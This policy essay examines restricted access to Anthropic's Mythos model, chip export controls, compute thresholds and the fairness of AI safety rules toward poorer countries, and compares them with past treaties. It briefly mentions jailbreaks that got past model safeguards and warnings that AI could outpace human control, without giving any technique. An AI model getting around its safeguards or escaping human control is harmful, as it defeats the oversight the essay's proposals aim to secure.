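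Anthropic believed the government was reacting to a "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards. The company had seen the technique reveal only a few minor, already known flaws, and said other public models could find them.

American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first. On 26 June the US government let more than 100 of them use it again, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). Four days later the government lifted the limits on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

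The four-day gap did little harm by itself, but the order showed customers in every other country that the US government could take away a model overnight without a detailed public explanation. A hospital in Nairobi that had built its security around Fable would have had no warning and nobody in Kenya to appeal to.

### Who can apply now

Anthropic widened access again in August and October. According to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026), a notice from Thailand's cyber agency, the August changes let defenders use Mythos 5's abilities through security companies' products. Anthropic also offered $35 million in free use to open-source developers.

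Since 6 October, security workers have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes:

| Level | Main use | Who can apply | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Finding flaws and responding to attacks | Organisations and individuals on a paid plan | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised attacks on systems to test them | Organisations that can prove their experience | Two weeks, currently longer |
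| Specialized | High-risk tests of power grids, payment networks and similar systems | Organisations authorised to test such systems | No target; the US government takes part in the review |

The times are Anthropic's targets. The programme's rules contain no list of eligible countries, so a bank in Zambia could seemingly apply on the same terms as one in France. This is a large change from April, when Anthropic chose the participants itself. The change came six months after the first partners got Mythos. The number of successful applicants from developing countries is not public.

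### What the restriction protected and what it cost

The case for restricting Mythos is strongest for software that everyone shares. If a partner in California repairs a flaw in Linux, a bank in Dhaka that installs the update is safer too. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone on 7 April, criminals would have had it before developers could repair any of them. Institutions that are slow to install updates, many of them in poorer countries, would probably have suffered most.

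The argument is weaker for software that only one company uses. Razorpay's own payment code is not part of Linux, and no American partner had a reason to check it. If criminals gained similar abilities before Razorpay could test that code, the company would be less prepared for the new danger than JPMorgan.

Tuhu Nugraha, an Indonesian analyst, makes the broader complaint in Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South’s AI Governance Dilemma*. He argues that the Global South has less time and information to prepare, and little say over what counts as a harm or where the thresholds should be. He wants early warnings, limited testing partnerships, and exercises in which banks, energy companies and public agencies practise for an attack, but he doesn't ask companies to release dangerous models to everyone. He also suggests that developing countries share warnings with one another.

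Someone can accept both arguments, because one is about whether to restrict the model and the other is about whom to include. The Mythos case therefore gives little support to the view that safety restrictions are bad for poorer countries in general, and much more to the complaint that a private company, in consultation with one government, decided who could prepare first.

It is unclear how much harm the delay caused. None of these reports describes an attack on a poorer country that earlier access would have prevented. The head start may also have been shorter than Anthropic expected. In June it predicted that many rivals would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released a few weeks after Mythos, had already done slightly better on the British institute's hardest hacking tasks. If criminals could get around the safeguards on a rival model, withholding Mythos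 protected everyone less, and those without Mythos also had less time to prepare.

### Equal treatment of defenders

Staged access could be fairer without becoming open access. A developer might first give the model to the makers of shared software and to national cyber response teams in every region, all on the same day. The teams could then test the systems that matter most in their own countries. The developer would choose those systems based on the share of a country's people who would lose an essential service, as well as the total number affected.

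Cost would also affect access. Anthropic set the later price of Mythos Preview at $25 per million tokens of text the model reads and $125 per million it writes. A scan that read 100 million tokens of code and wrote 10 million would cost $3,750. A national bank could afford that easily, but a small rural lender might struggle to pay for regular scans. Anthropic has set aside up to $15 million to help American state, local, tribal and territorial governments with cyber defence, according to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*. Whether it offers a similar fund to low-income countries would be a reasonable test of equal treatment.

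But free use of such models would not be enough. Anthropic wrote in June that the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and repairing the flaws they find. A lender with one technician could receive a list of 200 flaws and fix very few of them, so equal treatment would probably have to include providing people who can do the repairs.

The application requirements could also exclude capable people. A small testing firm that applies for Red Team access without a recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ two testers with security certificates, and provide evidence of recent work. These precautions are sensible because every approved user is another possible source of leaks. A regional response team could perhaps vouch for firms that have the skills but can't afford the certificates.

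Ideally, someone other than the developer would make these decisions. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually take over large cybersecurity projects of this kind. Such a body could publish how many applications it refused from each country and why, without naming the applicants.

### Compute thresholds

Governments can also limit AI through compute, the computing power needed to train and run models. A compute threshold applies extra rules to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

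By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token of training text. A model with one trillion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, would need 6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 1.7 × 10<sup>13</sup>, or about 1.02 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which is just over the threshold.

A developer whose model crossed the executive order's threshold had to report to the government but could still train and release the model. The direct burden fell on large developers, most of them American, and no company in Malawi was close to the threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

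### Chip export controls

Export controls restrict access to hardware. A government sets limits on a chip's processing power and on how fast it exchanges data with other chips, and companies need a licence to sell chips above those limits to certain countries. The United States adopted such rules in October 2022 to slow the modernisation of China's military.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule extending the system to most of the world. Trusted allies would get advanced chips easily, countries the administration saw as threats would get almost none, and everyone else would face quotas. The rule also covered exports of the most advanced models' weights, the files that hold what a model has learned.

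The middle group included India and Kenya, but also Switzerland. Orders of up to about 1,700 advanced chips were exempt, so the quotas would mainly have limited large data centres. In May 2025, two days before most of the rule was due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it, calling it a burden on industry and bad for diplomacy. The quotas therefore never directly deprived a developing country of chips, though they may have discouraged some investors for a few months.

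### The argument that scarcity enforces underdevelopment

In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue that these policies are based on the mistaken belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much computing power was used to train it. Their counterexamples include Ukraine's military, which uses models roughly a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on modest hardware, and Chinese companies that trained leading models on chips American rules allowed them to buy.

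Their argument about the Global South runs roughly as follows:

1. Compute rules sort countries by wealth and alliances, not by evidence that they would misuse AI.
2. Countries that can't get enough computing power have to rent AI from companies in rich countries.
3. The rules overlook small systems, such as imported surveillance tools, that already harm people in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America.
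4. The Global South therefore gets scarcity without much protection, which Gupta and Reddie call "enforced technological underdevelopment".

The first step is a fair description of the 2025 quotas. The third step is also convincing, and it matches Liz Orembo's point that tests of frontier models miss many of the harms AI does in Africa.

The second step needs more evidence. Most poor countries lacked advanced chips long before 2022, because chips, data centres and reliable electricity are expensive. Gupta and Reddie don't give examples of a university or company in a developing country that could afford chips but could not get a licence. They also treat compute thresholds as a barrier to local innovation, but that criticism fits chip quotas much better, because a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would affect almost no local developers.

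Mythos also complicates their view of where danger comes from. Anthropic attributes its hacking ability to general skill at coding and reasoning, so at least some dangerous abilities appear first in large general-purpose models. A compute threshold might cover such a model, but it would become less useful as developers learned to get the same results with less computing power.

Gupta and Reddie would replace compute thresholds with regularly updated tests of what AI systems can do. This would be fairer to a country that wants many chips for weather forecasting or medical research. But Mythos would surely have shown dangerous hacking ability in such tests, and someone would still have had to decide who could use it.

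### Proposals to pace frontier AI

Many of the 2026 calls to pace frontier AI came from people worried about losing control of it, while Pakistan's foreign minister feared that pacing could turn into gatekeeping. The non-binding appeal from Finland and Norway does not limit how fast AI can be developed, but it asks for mandatory tests and capability thresholds, which a pacing rule would probably need.

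A law based on such ideas would directly bind the companies that train frontier models, and most of those companies are in the United States and China. It would give a ministry in Malawi no new duties, though people in Malawi might wait longer for better models.

Whether the law would freeze the present ranking of countries depends on its design. Suppose the leading developer produces a new generation of models every six months, and a developer in India is two generations, or 12 months, behind:

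| Rule | Effect on the Indian developer |
|---|---|
| Developers at the frontier stop for six months | It can close the gap to one generation |
| Every developer waits an extra three months before each new generation | It stays two generations behind, and the gap grows to 18 months |
| Only developers that already have a licence can train larger models | It may never catch up |
| Developers can train as before but must delay releases | The leader keeps its advantage in private |

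The Indian developer benefits from the first rule only if it can get enough chips, so a pause combined with tight chip quotas could still keep today's leaders ahead. The last rule resembles what happened with Mythos, which Anthropic and its partners used while the public waited. To avoid preserving the current leaders' advantage, a pacing rule should cover training as well as release, apply the same capability limits to newcomers and incumbents, and expire unless governments renew it.

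A rule that bound only American companies could change the ranking rather than preserve it. During the June ban, Sakana AI in Tokyo and 360 Security in Beijing launched models that they marketed as alternatives to Anthropic's (Constantin, 2026, *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on*). Companies have an interest in making that comparison, so the launches don't show that the alternatives were as capable. But a country that loses access to one supplier will look for another, and the new supplier may have weaker safeguards.

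### Safety, rivalry or profit

The cases above have different mixtures of motives:

| Decision | Evidence of a safety motive | Evidence of rivalry or profit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos, April 2026 | It gave up sales of its best model and offered defenders free use | It wrote that the US and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI |
| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | It seems to have followed a report of a jailbreak | It applied by nationality, and American organisations regained Mythos 5 first |
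| US chip controls, October 2022 | Advanced chips can help a military build weapons | The stated aim was to slow one rival |
| US quotas, January 2025 | Officials had warned about biological weapons and cyberattacks | Allies faced fewer limits |

The June order is the hardest to classify. If the danger was a jailbreak, the user's nationality should not have mattered, because an American criminal could use the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. That suggests a motive other than safety, but export law may have been the quickest legal tool available, since the American testing scheme is voluntary and gives officials no power to block a release. Anthropic says the order's letter gave no details of the government's concern, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

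Why Anthropic chose its Mythos partners is unclear for a similar reason. TechCrunch, quoted in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, described the countries added in June as "friendly to the U.S." Friendly governments may also have safer networks and closer contact with American security officials, which would be a legitimate reason to choose them first. Anthropic has not published a list of applicants, so outsiders cannot check whether, for example, it turned down a well-protected bank in Brazil while accepting a less secure one in Spain.

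The US government's later decisions on chips look more commercial. In December 2025 it let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved customers in China in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie see this as proof that officials will renegotiate a security limit for enough money. A defender could answer that the H200 was no longer the most advanced chip, or that sales would keep China dependent on American suppliers. But the second defence is about rivalry rather than safety, and neither explains why taking a share of the revenue would make the sales safer.

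## Whether rules against a shared danger need every country's consent

Rules on frontier AI can probably be legitimate without every country's consent. If every country had to agree, any one government could block protection for everyone else. But countries exposed to the danger still have a strong claim to be heard.

### Consent, a say and the right to rule

International law is traditionally based on state consent. A treaty binds only the states that agree to it. Even the UN Security Council's power to issue binding orders comes from a treaty that every UN member accepted.

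Under the standard of state consent, six countries can't impose duties on Nigeria by signing an agreement among themselves. But Nigeria can't stop them from signing it, even if the agreement affects which AI models Nigerians can use. The standard therefore supports the authorship claim less than it first seems to.

A rule meant to bind every country is much harder to agree on. Suppose each of the 193 UN members independently has a 99% chance of accepting it. The chance that all of them accept is 0.99<sup>193</sup>, or about 14%. Governments often follow their allies, so their decisions aren't independent, but a unanimity requirement would still block many popular rules.

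Under the all-affected principle, everyone a decision affects should have a say in it. For example, a village downwind of a polluting factory has a claim to be heard even if the factory is across a border. UN Secretary-General António Guterres came close to endorsing this principle in November when he argued that countries exposed to AI should have a voice in decisions about it, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026).

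The principle doesn't specify how much a decision must affect people before they get a say, though, and almost every decision about frontier AI affects almost everyone a little, so someone has to set a threshold. "A say" could also mean a chance to comment, a vote or a veto, and only a veto amounts to requiring consent. For example, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, asked for the opportunity to shape the rules, and her country could have that opportunity and still be outvoted.

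The consent of governments can also differ from the consent of people. If every state has one vote, each of Tuvalu's about 10,000 residents has over 100,000 times the voting weight of a resident of India. A government that jails its critics may not represent the people a rule affects.

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a more detailed standard for global institutions. They define legitimacy as the right to rule, which is different from being believed to have that right. If an institution has the right, people have a reason to follow its rules, or at least not to obstruct them, even when they doubt the merits of a particular rule.

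Buchanan and Keohane reject state consent as the test of legitimacy because many governments abuse their own citizens and so have no legitimacy to pass on to an institution. They add that requiring every state's agreement would give a "legitimacy veto to tyrannies". They respond to the possible defence that a veto protects weak countries by arguing that powerful states generally threaten weak ones more when acting outside institutions than inside them. The American order of June 2026 against foreign users of Anthropic's models fits this description, because foreign customers had no shared institution in which to object.

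They are more sympathetic to requiring the consent of democracies that respect their citizens' rights, and would presume that an institution without that consent is illegitimate. But they don't think such consent is enough to make an institution legitimate. A weak country may agree only because staying out would do it too much harm, as with the World Trade Organization. Democracies also tend to be richer and answer to their own voters, so a group of them could neglect the world's poorest people. Full global democracy, in which everyone has an equal say, isn't realistic because no worldwide political community exists to support it.

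Their own standard has several parts:

- The institution must not persist in serious injustices, especially violations of basic human rights.
- It must provide benefits that people could not otherwise get, and no feasible alternative should do much better.
- Its conduct must broadly match its stated procedures and goals.
- Outsiders must be able to get the information they need to judge it, and to challenge whom it answers to.

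The requirement about outsiders matters most for countries that don't build frontier AI. Buchanan and Keohane point out that the World Bank was highly accountable, but mainly to its biggest donors. An AI safety institute that answers every question from its own parliament could similarly be unaccountable to people in other countries.

### The argument against rules made by a few

The argument that rules made without the affected countries lack procedural legitimacy goes roughly like this:

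1. People who make rules for others need a right to do so, and not just the power.
2. That right depends partly on whether the people affected had a fair say.
3. Rules on frontier AI affect people everywhere, because they determine which dangers developers must prevent and who gets the models.
4. Many countries have had no real say in those rules.
5. So the rules lack procedural legitimacy, even if they are good rules.

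Political theorists have begun to apply this kind of reasoning to AI. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Jonas Tallberg and colleagues, discusses work by Eva Erman and Markus Furendal. It describes one view on which global AI governance is democratically legitimate only if the decision process is open to democratic influence. It may also matter a great deal which kind of body adopts a rule and what gives that body its authority.

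The US Congress, a treaty conference or a group of ten companies could each adopt the same testing rule. Congress gets its authority from American voters, and a treaty conference gets it from governments. The companies can make promises about their own models, but that gives them no authority over anyone else's. Tallberg and colleagues add that a full democratic theory of AI governance has to consider outcomes as well as procedures.

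The claim that many countries had no say is partly out of date, since 163 countries sent delegations to the Geneva Dialogue. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a paper from November 2026, still finds decision-making highly concentrated. It cites an index of 40 countries in which only six had signed all five major international declarations on AI safety. That measure is demanding, since a country that signed four of the five isn't counted among the six. Some governments may also have been invited to sign and declined.

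Even if every step of the argument is right, its conclusion is limited. Suppose six governments agree to stop AI models from helping people design pathogens. Kenya has good reason to welcome the result, even though it had no part in the decision. But the six governments can't expect Kenya to accept their next rule simply because they made it. This matters for AI because the rules will have to change often as models improve.

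### Urgency

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, made the argument from urgency on 30 November, saying that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months" (CNA, *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The day before, the leaders of Britain's AI Security Institute had told him in a letter that nobody yet knows how to make sure an AI model always does what its developers want (Faisal, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, 2026). If the danger is a year or two away, a treaty that takes ten years to negotiate will come too late.

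Writing on the academic blog The Global, Emrys Schoemaker draws on an essay by Frederike Kaltheuner to criticise this way of arguing. People treat one contestable forecast about AI as settled, then present a hard bargain as the only responsible choice. Countries with little capacity end up choosing between patrons. Within a fortnight in July, the UN, China and the head of Google DeepMind each promoted a different model of governance.

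This criticism applies less to the institute's letter than to Burnham's remark, because the letter describes what researchers can't do today rather than making a forecast. The letter is evidence that the danger is real, but it offers little evidence of how soon the danger might arrive.

Even a correct forecast can justify only acting before consultation is finished, not failing to start it. Governments at Bletchley warned of catastrophic harm in 2023, so those that still haven't consulted most of the world can't blame a lack of time alone. Urgency is also a better argument for a temporary rule than a permanent one. Governments could let an emergency rule expire after two years unless a wider group renewed it.

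### Good results from an imperfect procedure

Another reply is that an institution can earn its authority by what it achieves. Lefkowitz (2016) argues in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* that international law and institutions can have some legitimacy on these grounds, even if they are neither democratic nor the product of free and fair agreement.

Buchanan and Keohane accept a version of this too. They would sometimes support an institution that fails one or two of their criteria if there is no feasible alternative, the situation without it is grim enough, and it has the means and political will to correct its faults. A quick agreement on frontier AI among a few governments might well meet the first two conditions. The third is harder to meet, because the founders would need a credible plan for bringing in other countries. Without one, a temporary exclusion could last for decades.

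Justifying a rule by its results is harder when people disagree about which results are good. A rule that prevents cyberattacks but delays a diagnostic tool by a year might seem like a success to people in London and a failure to people in Lilongwe, Malawi. If only people in London evaluate the rule, it will be judged a success.

Buchanan and Keohane also admit that asking institutions only to respect basic rights doesn't answer the complaint that rich countries dominate the institutions and take more than their share of the benefits. Good results can therefore give other countries a reason to support an institution without making it fair.

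In 2016, Lefkowitz made a separate argument against basing global democracy on affected interests. He argued that countries didn't yet depend on one another enough for justice between their citizens to require a common legal order that greatly weakens national sovereignty. A technology that could kill people everywhere might create that degree of dependence, at least for a narrow set of rules.

### Rules that bind only frontier developers

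One reply to the objection is that most countries have nothing to consent to, because the rules give them no new duties. If the United States makes companies in California test their models, Malawi doesn't have to do anything. The United States doesn't need Malawi's permission for that, just as it doesn't need it to inspect Californian factories.

That is convincing for some rules, but others have large effects on people they don't bind:

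| Rule for frontier developers | Effect on a country that builds no frontier AI | Strength of its claim to a say |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous abilities | Perhaps a short wait for new models | Modest, mostly about which dangers to test for |
| Report serious incidents | Earlier warnings, if it is on the list to receive them | Strong on who gets the warnings |
| Slow down training | Less risk, but later benefits | Strong |
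| Stop publishing models that anyone can download | Local developers lose models they could adapt | Strong |
| Sell the best models only to approved countries | It may lose access altogether | Very strong |

The June order is an example of the last kind. It bound one American company, but it was aimed at foreigners.

Another difficulty is that today's frontier developers may not be the only ones in five years. If an Indian company reaches the frontier in 2030, it will have to follow tests and thresholds that others designed before it could take part. A scheduled review of the rules would help, especially if countries with rising developers could vote in it.

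### The risk that nobody agreed to

So far the replies have defended rules against the charge that they lack consent. A different reply is that building frontier AI lacks consent too:

1. Frontier AI could cause very large harm, and nobody has a reliable method for ruling that out.
2. Some of the harm could reach people in every country.
3. Most of these people, and most of their governments, never agreed to the risk.
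4. So a world without rules also imposes something on people without asking them, and leaving developers alone isn't neutral.

Someone who objects that Kenya had no say in a testing rule should object at least as strongly that it had no say in the decision to build the model, since the model might contribute to a pandemic, while the rule might delay a product. If lack of consent is the problem, the remedy is to control frontier developers more tightly and give the countries at risk a share in that control.

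A similar position emerged at the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), Mottley reported that participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. She also wanted every country to be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Barbados, a small developing country, was therefore asking for both tighter control and a larger role.

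The reply also exposes a problem with requiring unanimity, which favours whatever happens by default if talks fail. At present the default is development with few limits, so companies keep building if countries can't all agree on new rules. If building itself needed every country's agreement, companies would have to stop when talks failed.

Critics of the reply can point out that nearly everything people do imposes some risk on strangers. Aeroplanes can crash into houses, and coal plants in one country warm others. Nobody could build much if every person or government could veto every risk. A more reasonable version of the reply would require consent, or at least a strong say, only for risks that are large, hard to avoid and taken mostly for someone else's benefit. Frontier AI seems to meet this description if the chance of catastrophe is anywhere near 1%, but the argument is much weaker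 if the chance is one in a billion.

Delay also harms people who didn't consent to it, such as a patient who dies because a diagnostic tool came a year late. Many people think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, so they would give more weight to the risk from building AI. But someone who rejects that distinction would have to compare the expected deaths from building with those from delay.

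The reply doesn't give the United States or Britain the right to write the rules alone, either. Both host frontier developers and gain tax revenue, jobs and power from them. If those developers impose a risk on Malawi without its consent, their home governments are partly judging their own case. The reply also doesn't excuse restrictions that don't reduce the danger, such as a ban based only on nationality. If people in Malawi bear the risk, it is hard to justify keeping the results of safety tests from them.

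### A quick agreement or a universal one

Whether universal agreement is worth waiting for depends on how long it would take and how much more it would reduce the risk. Suppose that without any rules the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year. A few countries could reach an agreement now, but it would cut that risk by only 40% because some developers would remain outside it. A universal agreement would take three years to reach but cut the risk by 70% because more developers would comply.

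Over ten years, the quick agreement leaves a risk of 0.6% a year, or 6% in total. The universal one leaves three years at 1% and seven at 0.3%, or 5.1%. Waiting is slightly safer, but small changes in the assumptions reverse this:

| Assumption | Risk with the quick agreement | Risk with the universal agreement | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 6.0% | 5.1% | Universal |
| Universal agreement cuts risk by only 50% | 6.0% | 6.5% | Quick |
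| Universal agreement takes five years | 6.0% | 6.5% | Quick |
| Risk without rules is 2% a year for the first three years | 7.8% | 8.1% | Quick |

These totals add up the yearly risks, which is accurate enough when the risks are this small. In the basic case, the universal agreement must cut the risk by more than 57% to make up for a three-year wait. If the danger is concentrated in the next few years, as Burnham fears, the requirement rises to about 74%.

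Governments can start with the quick agreement and replace it with the universal one after three years. This lowers the total risk to 3.9%, which is less than under either agreement alone.

The main worry about doing both is that a quick agreement might ruin the chance of a universal one, because excluded countries resent it or its members see no need to reopen it. In the worst case, the quick agreement stays in place and the ten-year risk is 6%. Waiting would be better only if universal talks had at least an 82% chance of success, because failed talks would leave the full 10% risk. Few people would put the chance that high, given the US government's opposition to global AI rules.

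The numbers are invented, and they leave out fairness. They also don't show which countries produce the extra compliance. Most of it would probably come from the United States and China, which is a good reason to include China but gives little reason to include a country like Malawi.

Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) argue in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* that more countries matter than most people assume, and name India, Singapore and Brazil among those that could be influential. Companies could train dangerous models in data centres in the Global South, and local developers could turn a model that anyone can download into something riskier. Some of these countries supply workers who rate models' answers during training, and many have affected how well earlier international rules worked.

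This extends the practical case for inclusion to perhaps a few dozen countries. The other countries' claim to a say is based on how AI and its rules could affect their people, and doesn't depend on whether their cooperation makes a difference.

### Three attempts in late 2026

Governments have tried agreements that differ in how quickly they were made and how many countries they include. The quickest was the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), its signatories were six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

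The list was still open to additions. A version published the next day in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and omits one company, Japan's Sakana AI. The original six countries have under 2% of the world's people, and all nine have about 4%. Sierra Leone is the only one of the nine that almost everyone would place in the Global South.

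The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) describes frontier AI's opportunities and risks as "inherently global". Its signers promised early warnings of serious incidents and a common framework for evaluating models. Developers promised to build ways of shutting down their models, including during training and internal use, and to support outside evaluation "where appropriate".

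*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the talks. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak, and it contains no shared limits on risk.

The Paris Call raises no problem of consent, because the signers made promises only for themselves. It is more open to the complaint about procedure, because the companies got to sign a text on global risks that most of the world's governments had no part in writing. About 50 people took part in the discussions, in Paris or by video, so inviting ten more leaders from Africa and Asia would hardly have delayed it.

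The agreement does rather well on openness, though, by Buchanan and Keohane's standard. The signers agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. If they do, a researcher in Dhaka could use the results to challenge OpenAI or the French government, even though Bangladesh did not sign.

Britain's planned Manchester Compact would involve bigger powers. Prime Minister Burnham wants nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He intends to pursue this through Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. The compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

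The G20 includes the United States and China as well as India, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and the African Union. This makes it much more representative than the Paris group, although most developing countries have no seat of their own. But broader membership brings more obstacles. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of a Politico report, describes the plan as a "coalition of the willing" and lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable.

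Britain will also seek this agreement before it introduces its own dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Common rules are easier for companies to follow, and Britain may fear losing business if it acts alone. But it doesn't need anyone's consent to regulate developers on its own territory, so if the talks drag on, it will be choosing to delay.

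Guterres's proposal would include the most countries. At the Bridgetown summit, he urged UN member states to take no more than a year to develop a framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day, he told the Security Council that the companies that build AI systems must also be held accountable, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports.

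| | Paris Call | Manchester Compact | Guterres's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Six governments at first, then nine, and about ten companies | G20 members, or those willing | All 193 UN members |
| Stage | Signed | Planned for 2027 | Proposed, with a deadline of about November 2027 |
| Main strength | Speed, and promises from leading developers | Could include both the US and China | Every country could have a say |
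| Main weakness | No shared limits on risk | Needs rivals to agree | No means of binding states that refuse |

A year is very little time for 193 governments to agree, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will inherit the deadline. Chatham House warned in August that a new Secretary-General could give the UN's AI Dialogue a lower priority. It also suggested letting smaller coalitions work out common standards that other countries could adopt later, to prevent gridlock. That is close to the combination that was safest in the example above.

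Adopting a finished standard gives a country little say in it, however. A coalition could give non-members more say by publishing its drafts, taking their comments and publicly explaining why it rejects any it rejects. Buchanan and Keohane recommend adapting such a procedure from national law. At a meeting after the Geneva Dialogue, participants asked for inclusion to go "beyond symbolic participation" and for organisers to be more open about how they set the agenda, according to Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026).

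### What the public prefers

Surveys can show what people are likely to accept, though they can't settle who has the right to rule. Lundgren and Tallberg's December 2025 experiment compared hypothetical AI rules made nationally with rules made through international collaboration. It also compared government regulation with self-regulation by technology companies.

| Country | People surveyed | National or international? | Government or companies? |
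|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 2,066 | International | Companies, slightly |
| China | 2,036 | National | Government |
| Germany | 2,010 | International | Government |
| India | 2,060 | International | No clear preference |
| South Africa | 2,026 | International | No clear preference |
| United Kingdom | 2,029 | International | Government |
| United States | 2,012 | No clear preference | Government |

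Across all seven countries, people chose international rules about three percentage points more often than national ones. This preference was small, roughly a quarter the size of their preference for safety over innovation. It was larger for military AI than for AI in workplaces or policing.

The two countries where people showed no preference for international rules are the two that dominate AI. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people's views follow their country's competitive position, as they do in trade and environmental politics. People in Brazil, India and South Africa wanted international rules, which counts against the idea that the public there sees such rules mainly as foreign interference.

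But the experiment didn't test whether inclusion makes rules more popular. "International" could have meant the whole UN to one respondent and a small group of allies to another. Someone in Johannesburg might prefer an international rule to a South African one, but change their mind after learning that six governments, most of them European, had written it.

A better experiment would describe the same testing rule to every respondent but vary whether six rich countries, the G20 or all UN members wrote it. It would also vary whether the respondent's own government had a vote, and whether the rule took effect in one year or four. With about 2,000 people each in countries such as Nigeria, Bangladesh and the United States, researchers could estimate how many years of delay people would accept in return for a vote. They could also ask about a rule that had already prevented an attack, to see whether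 good results make up for being left out.

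## What earlier treaties gave poorer countries in return for limits

Developing countries have accepted limits on dangerous technologies before, usually in return for something. The Montreal Protocol on ozone gave them later deadlines and a fund they help run, and every country joined. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered nuclear technology for peaceful use and a promise of disarmament that the nuclear powers haven't kept. In talks on sharing dangerous pathogens, rich and poor countries still disagree about the terms.

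| Agreement | Limit or duty | Promise in return | Delivered so far | Membership and compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer | Later deadlines and, from 1991, money for extra costs | Budgets of $450 million to $965 million every three years since 1994 | Every country belongs, and 99.5% of the chemicals are gone |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Never acquire nuclear weapons, and admit inspectors | Peaceful nuclear technology and talks on disarmament | Technical help worth roughly €90 million a year; fewer warheads, but no disarmament | Nearly every country belongs; a few cheated and one left |
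| WHO flu framework, 2011 | Share samples of flu viruses that could cause a pandemic | Vaccines in a pandemic and yearly payments from companies | About $28 million a year; the vaccine promise is untested | Covers all WHO members; sharing continues, with some delays |
| Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | Share other dangerous pathogens quickly | A share of vaccines, tests and medicines | Nothing yet | Countries can't sign until they finish an annex |

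### The Montreal Protocol

In 1987 governments agreed to cut the use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. These chemicals were found mainly in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and rich countries had used most of them. Developing countries that used very little could delay meeting the limits by ten years. For CFCs, the best known of these chemicals, the final deadlines were 1996 for rich countries and 2010 for developing ones.

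The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries extra time to cut their use of ozone-depleting chemicals, but China and India stayed out until governments agreed in 1990 to create a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change. The two countries had more than a third of the world's people and expected to make many refrigerators, which used these chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Money was probably not the only reason, because treaty members could not trade the chemicals with outsiders and companies were already developing substitutes.

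The Multilateral Fund pays the extra costs of complying, not the whole cost of running a cleaner factory. UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2025) lists what it covers for HFCs, a later group of chemicals that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. Governments extended the treaty to HFCs in 2016 through the Kigali Amendment. The Fund can pay for:

- profits that a producer loses by closing a plant or making less
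- compensation for workers who lose their jobs
- patents, designs and royalties for substitute technology
- new equipment and the safe use of flammable substitutes
- training for repair technicians and customs officers

In Jordan, for example, a Fund project gave a maker of rooftop air conditioners the equipment to switch from HFCs to propane. The smallest users of HFCs get much less. A country that uses under 15 tonnes a year for servicing equipment can get $135,000 towards its first 10% cut. In return, it must promise to make that cut without asking for more money, and it must report on its progress before each later payment.

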